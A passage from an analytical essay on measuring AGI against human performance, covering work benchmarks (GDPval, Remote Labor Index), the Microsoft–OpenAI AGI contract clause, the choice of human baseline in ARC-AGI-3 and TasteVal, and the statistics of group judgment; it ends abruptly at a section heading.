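A department needs more than checking to function. Somebody has to decide who does what, warn the next person about anything unusual, and deal with customers who change their minds. Somebody also has to take responsibility. For example, a manager who approves a payment has to answer for it if it turns out to be fraudulent. This is partly a question of law rather than ability, and Morris and colleagues would set it aside, but an employer who wants to replace the department still has to resolve it.

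However, an AI may not need to copy the department's structure. People hand work over because each of them knows only part of the job and has limited time. A single system that handled the whole claim would have fewer handovers and could skip the meetings. Comparing finished claims is fairer than marking the system down for not doing coordination it does not need. By that standard, the AI still has to match the department, not just the clerk. Hendrycks and colleagues' "economy-level" AI is at the far end of this scale.

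### Tests built from real jobs

Several groups have built benchmarks from work that people did for pay. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks are digital. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from their own work, each with a request, any reference files and a finished product.

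To score a model, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked the human's product and the model's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

Graders rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each score slightly above 50% on this measure, because a tie counts for both. So Opus 4.1 was close to, but still below, the standard of one experienced professional on single, self-contained tasks.

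Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an employer would save. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the tasks, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the task from scratch when the attempt is not good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time the expert would take alone, and w the share of attempts that are good enough. (They used the share that graders preferred to the human's work as a stand-in for w.) GPT-5 finished its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts and had a w of 39%. That gives about 360 minutes, so the expert with GPT-5 is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. With the older GPT-4o, for which w was 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than without AI. The break-even point is roughly R/H, or 27%.

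The estimate leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work, which makes AI look worse than it should. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which makes AI look better. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic". The most common rating was that the work was usable but not as good as the human's.

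Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI on whole projects instead of single tasks. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include work in game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

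| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One worker's task | A whole freelance project |
| Human comparator | One expert's finished product | One professional's finished product |
| Number scored | 220 | 230 |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Standard for success | At least as good as the human's product | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
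| Work left out | Physical work, communication between people | Physical work, projects that need interaction with people |
| Best result, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The best agent completed about six of the 230 projects to the required standard. The difference between a task and a project explains at most part of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, because the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, audio and video, which models of the time handled poorly. Still, GDPval itself provides some evidence that longer and less tidy work is harder for AI. Models won less often as the tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem, as employees routinely do.

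Neither benchmark compares AI with a team. Mazeika and colleagues describe the remote economy as "an aggregate of diverse human specializations and skills", and contrast it with the single well-educated person in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. An agent that scored 100% on Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark would have matched a 3D animator on one project and an architect on another, a composite standard that no individual freelancer could meet. But those professionals would have worked separately, and the benchmark excludes projects that required interaction with other people. GDPval also leaves out communication between people. Both benchmarks therefore omit the handovers between team members, and most of the checking and responsibility.

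These scores are more than a year old and probably far below what current systems could achieve. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, according to EconoTimes (2026). In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI features two newer benchmarks, AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam, and calls the model state of the art on professional work. That claim compares Astra with other AI models, whereas the Charter definition requires a comparison with the people who do the work. The announcement also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

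A test from November 2026 suggests that real jobs remained hard even for the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that employs her. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In the same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards". Both claims can be true, because a model can produce a professional-looking spreadsheet without being good enough to employ. Epoch is a single research organization, so results on its tasks are weak evidence about accounting or nursing.

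The other test is GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers eleven fields, including chip design, law, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. When Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced it in *GDPx*, the best model scored 12%. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but rated it poor at software engineering. They say it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. In their view, a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models will have the most impact, so GDPx omits government, real estate and insurance. That is reasonable for comparing expensive models with one another, but it makes GDPx less suitable for testing the Charter definition, because a benchmark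 that skips large industries can't show that an AI outperforms people at *most* valuable work.

### How the definition entered contracts

The Charter definition became financially important in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and received rights only to OpenAI technology that came before AGI. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a note in live coverage of the trial. The contract puts the Charter's wording in the singular, so a collection of separate specialist programs would have had a weaker claim to qualify.

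OpenAI said its own nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. As VentureBeat reported, this gave six people the power to end Microsoft's access to new technology, based on a definition with no test or threshold.

A later agreement reportedly added a financial threshold. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes an article in The Information, the AI had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the maximum returns that OpenAI's early investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the original article, which says that the systems needed "the ability to generate" these profits. The two companies could have argued for years about whether a system had that ability before it had earned the profits. OpenAI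 was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Profit is a poor measure of ability, although it is much easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". It depends on prices, competitors and the cost of computing. A narrow program that chose which advertisements to show could in principle earn $100 billion, and a very capable AI that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing. Profit also combines the AI's contribution with the work of everyone at the company, including the people who sell and maintain the AI. These problems are presumably why the companies also kept the first part of the definition.

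Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested an even broader economic test. Reuters reports that he dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real measure of success would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. Even an extremely capable AI could fail this test if companies were slow to adopt it.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Much less now depended on the outcome for Microsoft, which would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. But two important terms still turned on the panel's verdict:

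- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Reuters puts the share at about 20%.

OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or how they would test a system. The panel's members would still have had to decide what "most" and "humans" meant. In a February 2026 joint statement that Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged.

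Two months later they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced on April 27, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is the natural reading, though the announcement does not mention AGI or the expert panel.

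Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Early versions had vague conditions that led to long legal disputes over what the bonds covered, and the industry moved toward conditions that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. A calendar date is even easier to check. AGI may still appear in OpenAI's contracts, however. Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large investment from Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

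### Courts and statutes

The court could have examined the definition in Musk's lawsuit, but the case did not require it. Musk alleged that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, partly by violating its mission, which centers on AGI. As the trial closed, The Information reported that AGI had been a constant presence in the courtroom but had not been discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", and she barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

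Two of the best-known laws on advanced AI neither define AGI nor compare AI with people. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model could meet this definition and still be worse than a professional at all of those tasks. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computation used to train a model. A regulator can check whether a model meets that threshold without deciding which humans to compare it with, or how many.

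## Which human should the AI be compared with?

Someone who calls an AI "human-level" could be comparing it with a passer-by, a graduate, a working professional or the best person in the world. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the word "human" does not specify a definite point of comparison, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way of combining different abilities, and no set amount of time and other resources for the human. Majumdar concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition.

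This objection is fair when the phrase is used alone, but a tester can answer it by specifying which people the AI is compared with. In Majumdar's own framework, a claim of AGI must specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the AI may use. The AI succeeds at a task if its score meets a threshold, which a tester could set at the median score of, say, 500 Canadian adults given the same time limit. The claim would then be definite, although it would hold only relative to those adults and tasks.

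A single paper can compare AI with several kinds of people. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for AI models, uses a different human reference for each of three benchmarks. The first comes from members of the public playing each game for the first time. The second is the median score of players from a group of 106 online recruits, and the third is the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. A reader who sees three scores labeled "human" could easily assume they describe the same sort of person.

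### From a random adult to the best person alive

The lowest standard in common use is an adult chosen at random. People count as generally intelligent, so it seems odd to define general intelligence in a way that most of them fail. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument against requiring an AI to do everything that any human can do. People vary so much that this requirement includes things only a few geniuses can do, even though it sounds like ordinary human ability.

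Chollet also favors comparing AI with ordinary people. In a comment on the discussion site Hacker News, he wrote that many AI benchmarks use experts with PhDs as their baseline, whereas the testers for ARC-AGI-3 were "regular folks", many of them unemployed or under-employed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, he reasons that general intelligence means solving a new task independently, so if ordinary people can do this without instructions or tools, an AGI should not need special help.

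A random adult is a sensible comparison for puzzles that need no training, but a poor one for most skilled work. The median adult worldwide would score about zero on a test of translation from Finnish, so a program that knew twenty words would do better. The AI researcher Richard Ngo prefers experts for roughly this reason. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he writes that laypeople have very little experience with most tasks, so talk of beating "most humans" at coding or chess is neither well defined nor particularly relevant.

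Choosing educated adults solves part of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues use adults who have finished secondary school, because real situations call for knowledge and abilities that people typically develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. Education can matter even in tests of reasoning. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles based on distant analogies, used undergraduates in its human study and warns that someone may fail a puzzle because they don't know a particular physical law, not because they are bad at analogies. But a history graduate is still a layperson in surgery, and "educated" can mean anything from a high-school diploma to a doctorate.

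The median professional is a natural comparator for employers, who want to know whether an AI would do the job as well as the person they would otherwise hire. The comparison is also meaningful for skills that most people never learn. But as with Morris and colleagues' skilled adults, the comparator changes from task to task, and no single professional could meet the standard in every occupation. There are also many abilities, such as recognizing a friend's face, for which no profession sets the standard.

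Ngo doubts that the exact threshold among experts makes much difference, but others think it matters a great deal. One commenter on the LessWrong post reversed its title, arguing that a definition of AGI that includes most humans is the bad one, because "all the interesting stuff that humanity does" comes from people whom most others cannot match. Top experts are the more relevant comparison for someone who wants to know whether AI could make scientific discoveries or pose the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

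Beating a top expert is harder to define. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the string theorist Ed Witten, using intuitions built up over many years, could answer many questions about his subject in one second that were far beyond the AI of the time. Ngo replied that it is unfair to choose questions to fit what one expert has been studying, since an AI may know plenty about the wider field that the expert doesn't. The commenter suggested letting Witten pose a question that no AI could answer and then answer it himself. Ngo replied that one could equally ask an AI for a question that no human could answer in a second. Either side can win if it sets the questions, so whether an AI has beaten a top expert depends partly on who wrote the test.

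The best person alive is the strictest individual standard. A system that beats that person at a task is undoubtedly superhuman at it, and in chess, player ratings provide a reasonable way to find that person. For most tasks, nobody knows who the best person is, so testers have to use the best person in their sample. They can therefore raise or lower the "best human" score by changing the sample size. On average, the best of n randomly chosen people is at the n/(n + 1) point of the population, which is about the 91st percentile for 10 people and about the 99.9th for 1,000.

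### Composite baselines

"The best human" is also ambiguous when a test covers several tasks. Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective plans, then explained that he meant any one human across many domains, not the best human in each. In his example, the AI would write better business plans than any individual could, averaged across all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. Someone who had spent thirty years running airlines might still write a better plan for an airline.

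An AI that had to beat the airline expert on airlines, the best banker on banks and so on would be compared with a composite baseline, made up of different people's best results. Perhaps no single person could reach it. If mental abilities can interfere with each other, as Gopnik argues in Scientific American, being the best at one may make it harder to be the best at another.

Composite baselines can also come from ordinary scores. In Burnell and colleagues' framework, one possible profile is a system that scores above the human median on all ten mental faculties. That sounds like a description of a slightly above-average person, but few people would fit it. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty. If the ten faculties were statistically independent, the share of people above the median on all ten would be

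(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 0.1%.

Independence is unrealistic, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose instead that the scores are jointly normal (they follow a multidimensional bell curve) and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The share is then exactly 1 in 11, and the proof is short. Put each faculty on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write a person's score on faculty i as

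Xᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) / √2

where G and E₁ to E₁₀ are eleven independent draws from the standard normal distribution. G is common to all ten scores, while Eᵢ affects only one. Each Xᵢ then has the right mean and standard deviation, and any two have a correlation of 0.5 because half of their variance comes from G. These properties fully determine a joint normal distribution, so writing the scores in this way adds no further assumptions.

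The median of each score is 0. A person is above the median on faculty i when G + Eᵢ > 0, or Eᵢ > −G. They are above it on all ten faculties when −G is smaller than all of E₁ to E₁₀. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, −G is also a standard normal draw, and it is independent of the others. Each of these eleven independent draws from the same distribution is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that a person is above the median on all ten faculties is 1/11, or about 9%.

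By the same argument, −G is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven draws. So the number of faculties on which a person is above the median is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, and averages five.

The bar is thus well above "an average person", since ten out of eleven people would fail it with these correlations. Stronger correlations would let more people pass, up to half, and weaker ones would let fewer pass. Only about 1 person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, according to a numerical calculation with the same correlation of 0.5.

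An AI could fail the median test because of a single faculty. A system that beat 99% of people on nine faculties but only 40% on memory would fail, although most people have a less impressive profile. Failing therefore does not show that an AI is less capable than an average person.

A system can also pass without matching most people on all ten faculties. A system above all ten medians matches at least half the sample on each faculty, but it can be a different half each time. If it is only just above every median, the only people it is sure to match on all ten faculties are those below the median on all ten. With correlations of 0.5, that is again 1 person in 11. Testers could count and report how many people in the sample the AI equals or beats on every faculty.

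### ARC-AGI-3 and its human study

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of how a composite baseline can affect a headline. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games, which it calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private for testing AI.

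The human study took place at a testing center in San Francisco. ARC Prize did not select people for any special skill, and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. People had one attempt at each game. At 20 minutes they were prompted to finish, and at 30 they were cut off. According to the technical paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts on 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize's announcement of the data gives 458 people. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them independently completed every level.

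ARC Prize bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments on this rule. The statement means that at least two people solved each game, not that any one person solved all 135. Participants got through about nine games in a session, so a single session could not have shown that one person could solve them all.

Individuals had a much lower success rate. For each of the 25 public games, ARC Prize published how many people tried it and how many completed it. In total, 145 of the 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%. One game accounts for 54 of the attempts, but giving every game equal weight raises the figure only to 45%. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, compared with 2 of 14 for the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed.

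The 42% figure may underestimate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so many people stopped long before the time limit. Participants received $5 for each success and had a fixed session length, so they could sometimes earn more by giving up on a hard game and trying another. ARC Prize also counted only complete solutions, so finishing eight levels out of nine counted as a failure. However, it excluded attempts of 30 actions or fewer and some sessions in which people rushed through the games, and both exclusions probably raised the success rate. The public games are also deliberately easier than the private ones used to rank AI models, so individuals probably did worse on the private games.

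The "at least two" rule can also let through games that are too hard for most people. If each player has a 10% chance of completing a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two out of ten will complete it. A designer who tries many such games will end up with some that pass by luck.

Earlier ARC tests had a similar gap between individual and combined results. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post, collects the figures for the first two tests. In an independent study of ARC-AGI-1, online workers scored 64% on average on the public evaluation tasks, but for 99% of the tasks, at least one worker out of ten found the solution. For ARC-AGI-2, the post estimates from a chart in the technical paper that, on average, about 4.8 out of nine or ten people solved each task in the set used to rank AI models.

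| Test | Average success of individuals | Tasks that enough people solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation tasks | 64% | 99% (at least one person) |
| ARC-AGI-2, tasks used to rank models | About 53% or lower | 100% (at least two people) |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% | 100% (at least two people) |

The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 is slightly generous, because some tasks had several parts and a person who solved only one part was counted as solving the task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the study's 407 participants each worked alone on randomly assigned tasks, so, like the ARC-AGI-3 study, it did not test teamwork. The two people who first tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, but their composite score was 100% because each task was solved by at least one of them.

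Readers can easily mistake a composite score for a typical person's. ARC Prize's leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 listed a "Human Panel" with a score of 100%. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reported an AI system that scored 72.9%, and described the gap between the panel's score and the system's similar score on the public tasks as evidence of substantial headroom. The system did have room to improve, but if the estimate of 53% for the average participant is about right, it already scored some 20 points higher than that.

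The same confusion affected the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, whose headline was that humans solved 100% and the best AI models scored below 1%. The first number is the share of games that at least two people completed, while the second is an efficiency score. The LessWrong user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. From the published charts, momom2 roughly estimated that an average person would score 40% to 80% on the scale used for AI.

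The accusation is too strong, since ARC Prize published its selection rule and the recordings of people playing the public games. But momom2 is right that the two numbers measure different things. Using the estimated human average would have narrowed the gap without changing the conclusion, because even 40% was far above any model's score at the time. The choice matters much more once AI scores are within the human range.

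### From the second-best player to the median

Completing a game is only part of the ARC-AGI-3 score. The rest depends on how many actions the AI takes, compared with people who were also playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level that the AI completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A level that it does not complete scores zero. Later levels have more weight in the score for each game, and the final score is the average over all the games.

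At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten players. The Decoder explains that ARC Prize left out the top player to avoid relying on an outlier while still requiring competent play. On April 14, 2026, the baseline became the median player on each level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115% at the same time.

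ARC Prize gave two reasons, both from watching people and AI systems play the public games. The first was that with a baseline as strict as the second-best player's performance, one unlucky choice could dominate a score. In at least one level, players could not tell at the start which route was shortest, and a wrong early choice ruled out the lowest possible number of actions however well they played afterward. The second was that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still get less than 100%, because level scores were capped at 100% and the good levels could not make up for the bad one. Being above the median on all ten faculties is difficult for the same reason. Raising the maximum to 115% lets strength on some levels offset a small weakness on another.

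Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline was 25 under the old rule and is 30 under the new one. An AI that takes 50 actions would now score 36% instead of 25%, and one that takes 30 would score 100% instead of 69%. An AI that never completes the level scores zero under both rules. Models in April 2026 completed very few levels, so the change could raise their scores only slightly. ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point. The best of the four models tested at launch scored 0.37% under the original scoring and 0.5% in the April version of the technical paper. The change could matter more for stronger systems.

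"Median player" is a slightly misleading name for the new baseline, because ARC Prize takes the median only among people who completed the level. On hard levels, the baseline therefore describes an unusually successful group. Under ARC Prize's scoring guide, when the number of players is even, the baseline is the slower of the two in the middle. So if only two or three people complete a level, the baseline is the second-best player, as it was under the old rule. Fewer than four people completed the last level in 5 of the 25 public games.

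The new baseline is still a composite, since the median player may be a different person on each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels in one of two test set-ups. Astra therefore beat the typical successful player on nearly every level, which is harder than beating a typical participant overall. This does not show that Astra was more efficient than the best player.

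ARC Prize also tracks a stricter composite, which takes the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, but does not use it for scoring. *ARCANA* avoids confusion by reporting its human results in two rows, one for average accuracy and one for the share of tasks that at least two people solved.

### TasteVal and the best attempt on each task

A composite of experts can also be quite different from a single expert. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results, a skill it calls experimental research taste. The benchmark has eight problems in AI research, such as selecting good training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the person or model then reads the report and decides what to try next. Everyone has the same coding agent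 and up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each had research experience directly related to their problem and was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The expert baseline for a problem is the best human attempt at it.

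The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same result. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The quality of its final result was 1.14 times that of the expert baseline, a smaller advantage.

The 24 experts made 24 attempts in all, an average of three per problem, so the baseline combines the work of different people. The result therefore doesn't show that Opus 5.5 beat the best of the experts. If three equally good experts each attempted all eight problems, and chance decided who did best on each, the probability that one of them would come first on all eight is 3 × (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 2,187. The composite is therefore harder to beat than a typical member of the group would be. For the efficiency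 comparison, an appendix describes a finer composite that uses the least computing any expert needed to reach each score, so one expert might set the baseline early in a problem and another near the end.

The comparison is strict in another way, because Jaffe and Sherburn average a model's results over six attempts per problem but keep only the best human attempt. Yet the best of three experts is not necessarily outstanding. By the n/(n + 1) rule, that expert is on average at the 75th percentile of the group from which the three were drawn, and a leading researcher could be well above that on their own subject. Jaffe and Sherburn found that human performance varied widely, so the choice of expert matters more on these tasks than Ngo expected.

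The model can also have an average advantage without winning on every problem. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 8 on one problem and 0.5 on another average to 2. They report that the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between problems. An expert might therefore beat Opus 5.5 in their own specialty and lose badly elsewhere.

Comparing Opus 5.5 with one named expert across the whole benchmark would require that person to attempt all eight problems. The median expert worked for 67 hours on one problem, so all eight would take more than 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

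## How is the performance of a human team measured?

The composite human scores for ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal combine the results of people who never worked together. Psychologists call such people a nominal group. They work separately, and a researcher combines their results afterwards by some rule. In an interacting team, people work on the task together and give one joint answer. The same three people can score very differently in the two arrangements, so a team score is hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement produced it.

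Nominal groups are easy to form because a researcher can assemble them on paper from individual results. For example, 2 of 14 people completed the hardest public game in ARC-AGI-3. There are 364 ways to choose three of the 14, and 144 of them include at least one of the two who succeeded. A nominal group of three would therefore complete the game about 40% of the time, compared with 14% for one person. This doesn't show how three people would do if they played together and discussed each move.

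### Rules for combining separate answers

The 40% figure comes from the most generous rule, which counts a problem as solved if anyone in the group solves it. If each of k people has probability p of success, and their successes are independent, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

AI developers use the same rule when they report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

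Another rule is majority vote. For an odd number of people N, a majority is m = (N + 1)/2, and

P(majority is right) = Σ C(N, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)^(N−h), summed over h from m to N

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h people out of N. This sum is behind the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list five assumptions: people vote independently, they are all equally accurate, a simple majority decides, there are exactly two options of which one is correct, and both options are equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, 13 people who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct decision more than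 99% of the time.

With three people, the two rules give these results:

| Each person is right | One person | Majority of three | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 78.4% |

In the first row, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, for a total of 78.4%. In the second row, voting makes the group worse than one of its members, because the majority is usually wrong. Voting can still help when a question has many possible answers. If three people are each right 40% of the time and no two ever make the same mistake, the group will be right 49.6% of the time by taking the most common answer, or picking one at random when all three differ.

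When the answer is a number, such as the cost of a bridge, a group can average its members' estimates. If the errors are independent and center on zero, averaging n estimates divides the standard deviation of the error by √n. For example, if four people's errors each have a standard deviation of $12 million, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $6 million. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the members share. If all four leave out the cost of land, their average will tend to be too low by that amount.

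Groups can also send each question to the relevant specialist, like the lawyer, physician and engineer in the earlier example. If someone knows who is good at what, the group can give its more accurate members more votes. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. But if the better two decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

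If people judge independently and the two options are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for each person's vote is proportional to log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that the person is right. Under this rule, the best member sometimes decides alone, as in a group of three whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. If the weakest member improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time.

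### Shared blind spots

People's mistakes are rarely independent, even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. If one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and List point out in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that jurors in a trial all respond to the same evidence, so if it is misleading, adding jurors will not correct it.

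Suppose that three people each answer 70% of the questions correctly, but a fifth of the questions contain a trap that makes all three answer wrongly. Each person must then be right on 87.5% of the other questions. If their mistakes on those questions are independent, a majority is right on 76.6% of all the questions, slightly less than the 78.4% expected if all their mistakes were independent. The share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly falls further, from 97.3% to 79.8%. Adding more people who fall for the same traps cannot raise either score above 80%.

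The same thing happens to averages. If every pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four people estimating the cost of the bridge would have a joint error of $9.5 million instead of $6 million, and adding more people would never reduce it below about $8.5 million.

How a model's success rate varies across problems also affects pass@k. A model that always solves one half of a benchmark and never solves the other half scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 50% chance on every problem has the same average score on one attempt, but its pass@3 is 87.5%. Testers therefore cannot calculate pass@k from the average score and have to measure it, or at least estimate it problem by problem.

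Groups can also do better than they would if their members' mistakes were independent, provided the members tend to make different mistakes. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three people is sure to be wrong, nobody knows which, and each of the other two is right with probability r. If r is 90%, each person is right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right 81% of the time, whereas a majority of three independent people with the same accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time. This is a reason to put people with different training on a team, although their training probably rarely differs enough to produce such a pattern.

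### Recognizing the right answer

"Any correct answer counts" also overstates what a team can do, because a team normally has to submit one answer. In the original example with independent mistakes, the rule gives a score 18.9 points higher than majority vote. Those points all come from questions that only one of the three people gets right, so the team earns them only if that person persuades the other two. If that happens half the time, and the team never abandons a correct majority, its score is 87.9%.

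How often a group adopts a member's correct answer depends on whether the others can check it. Someone who solves an anagram only has to say the solution aloud, but someone with the best forecast of next year's sales may have no way to prove that it is the best. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* describes experiments in which groups looked for hypotheses to fit a set of evidence. In an experiment that allowed more time, groups performed as well as the best individuals. The groups also proposed new hypotheses during discussion, but very few were correct.

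So the rule suits problems with an easy and reliable check, such as a program that must pass a set of tests. A pass@k score likewise depends on something outside the model to identify the successful attempt. Without such a check, a user who receives ten different answers still has to choose one.

### What real groups achieve

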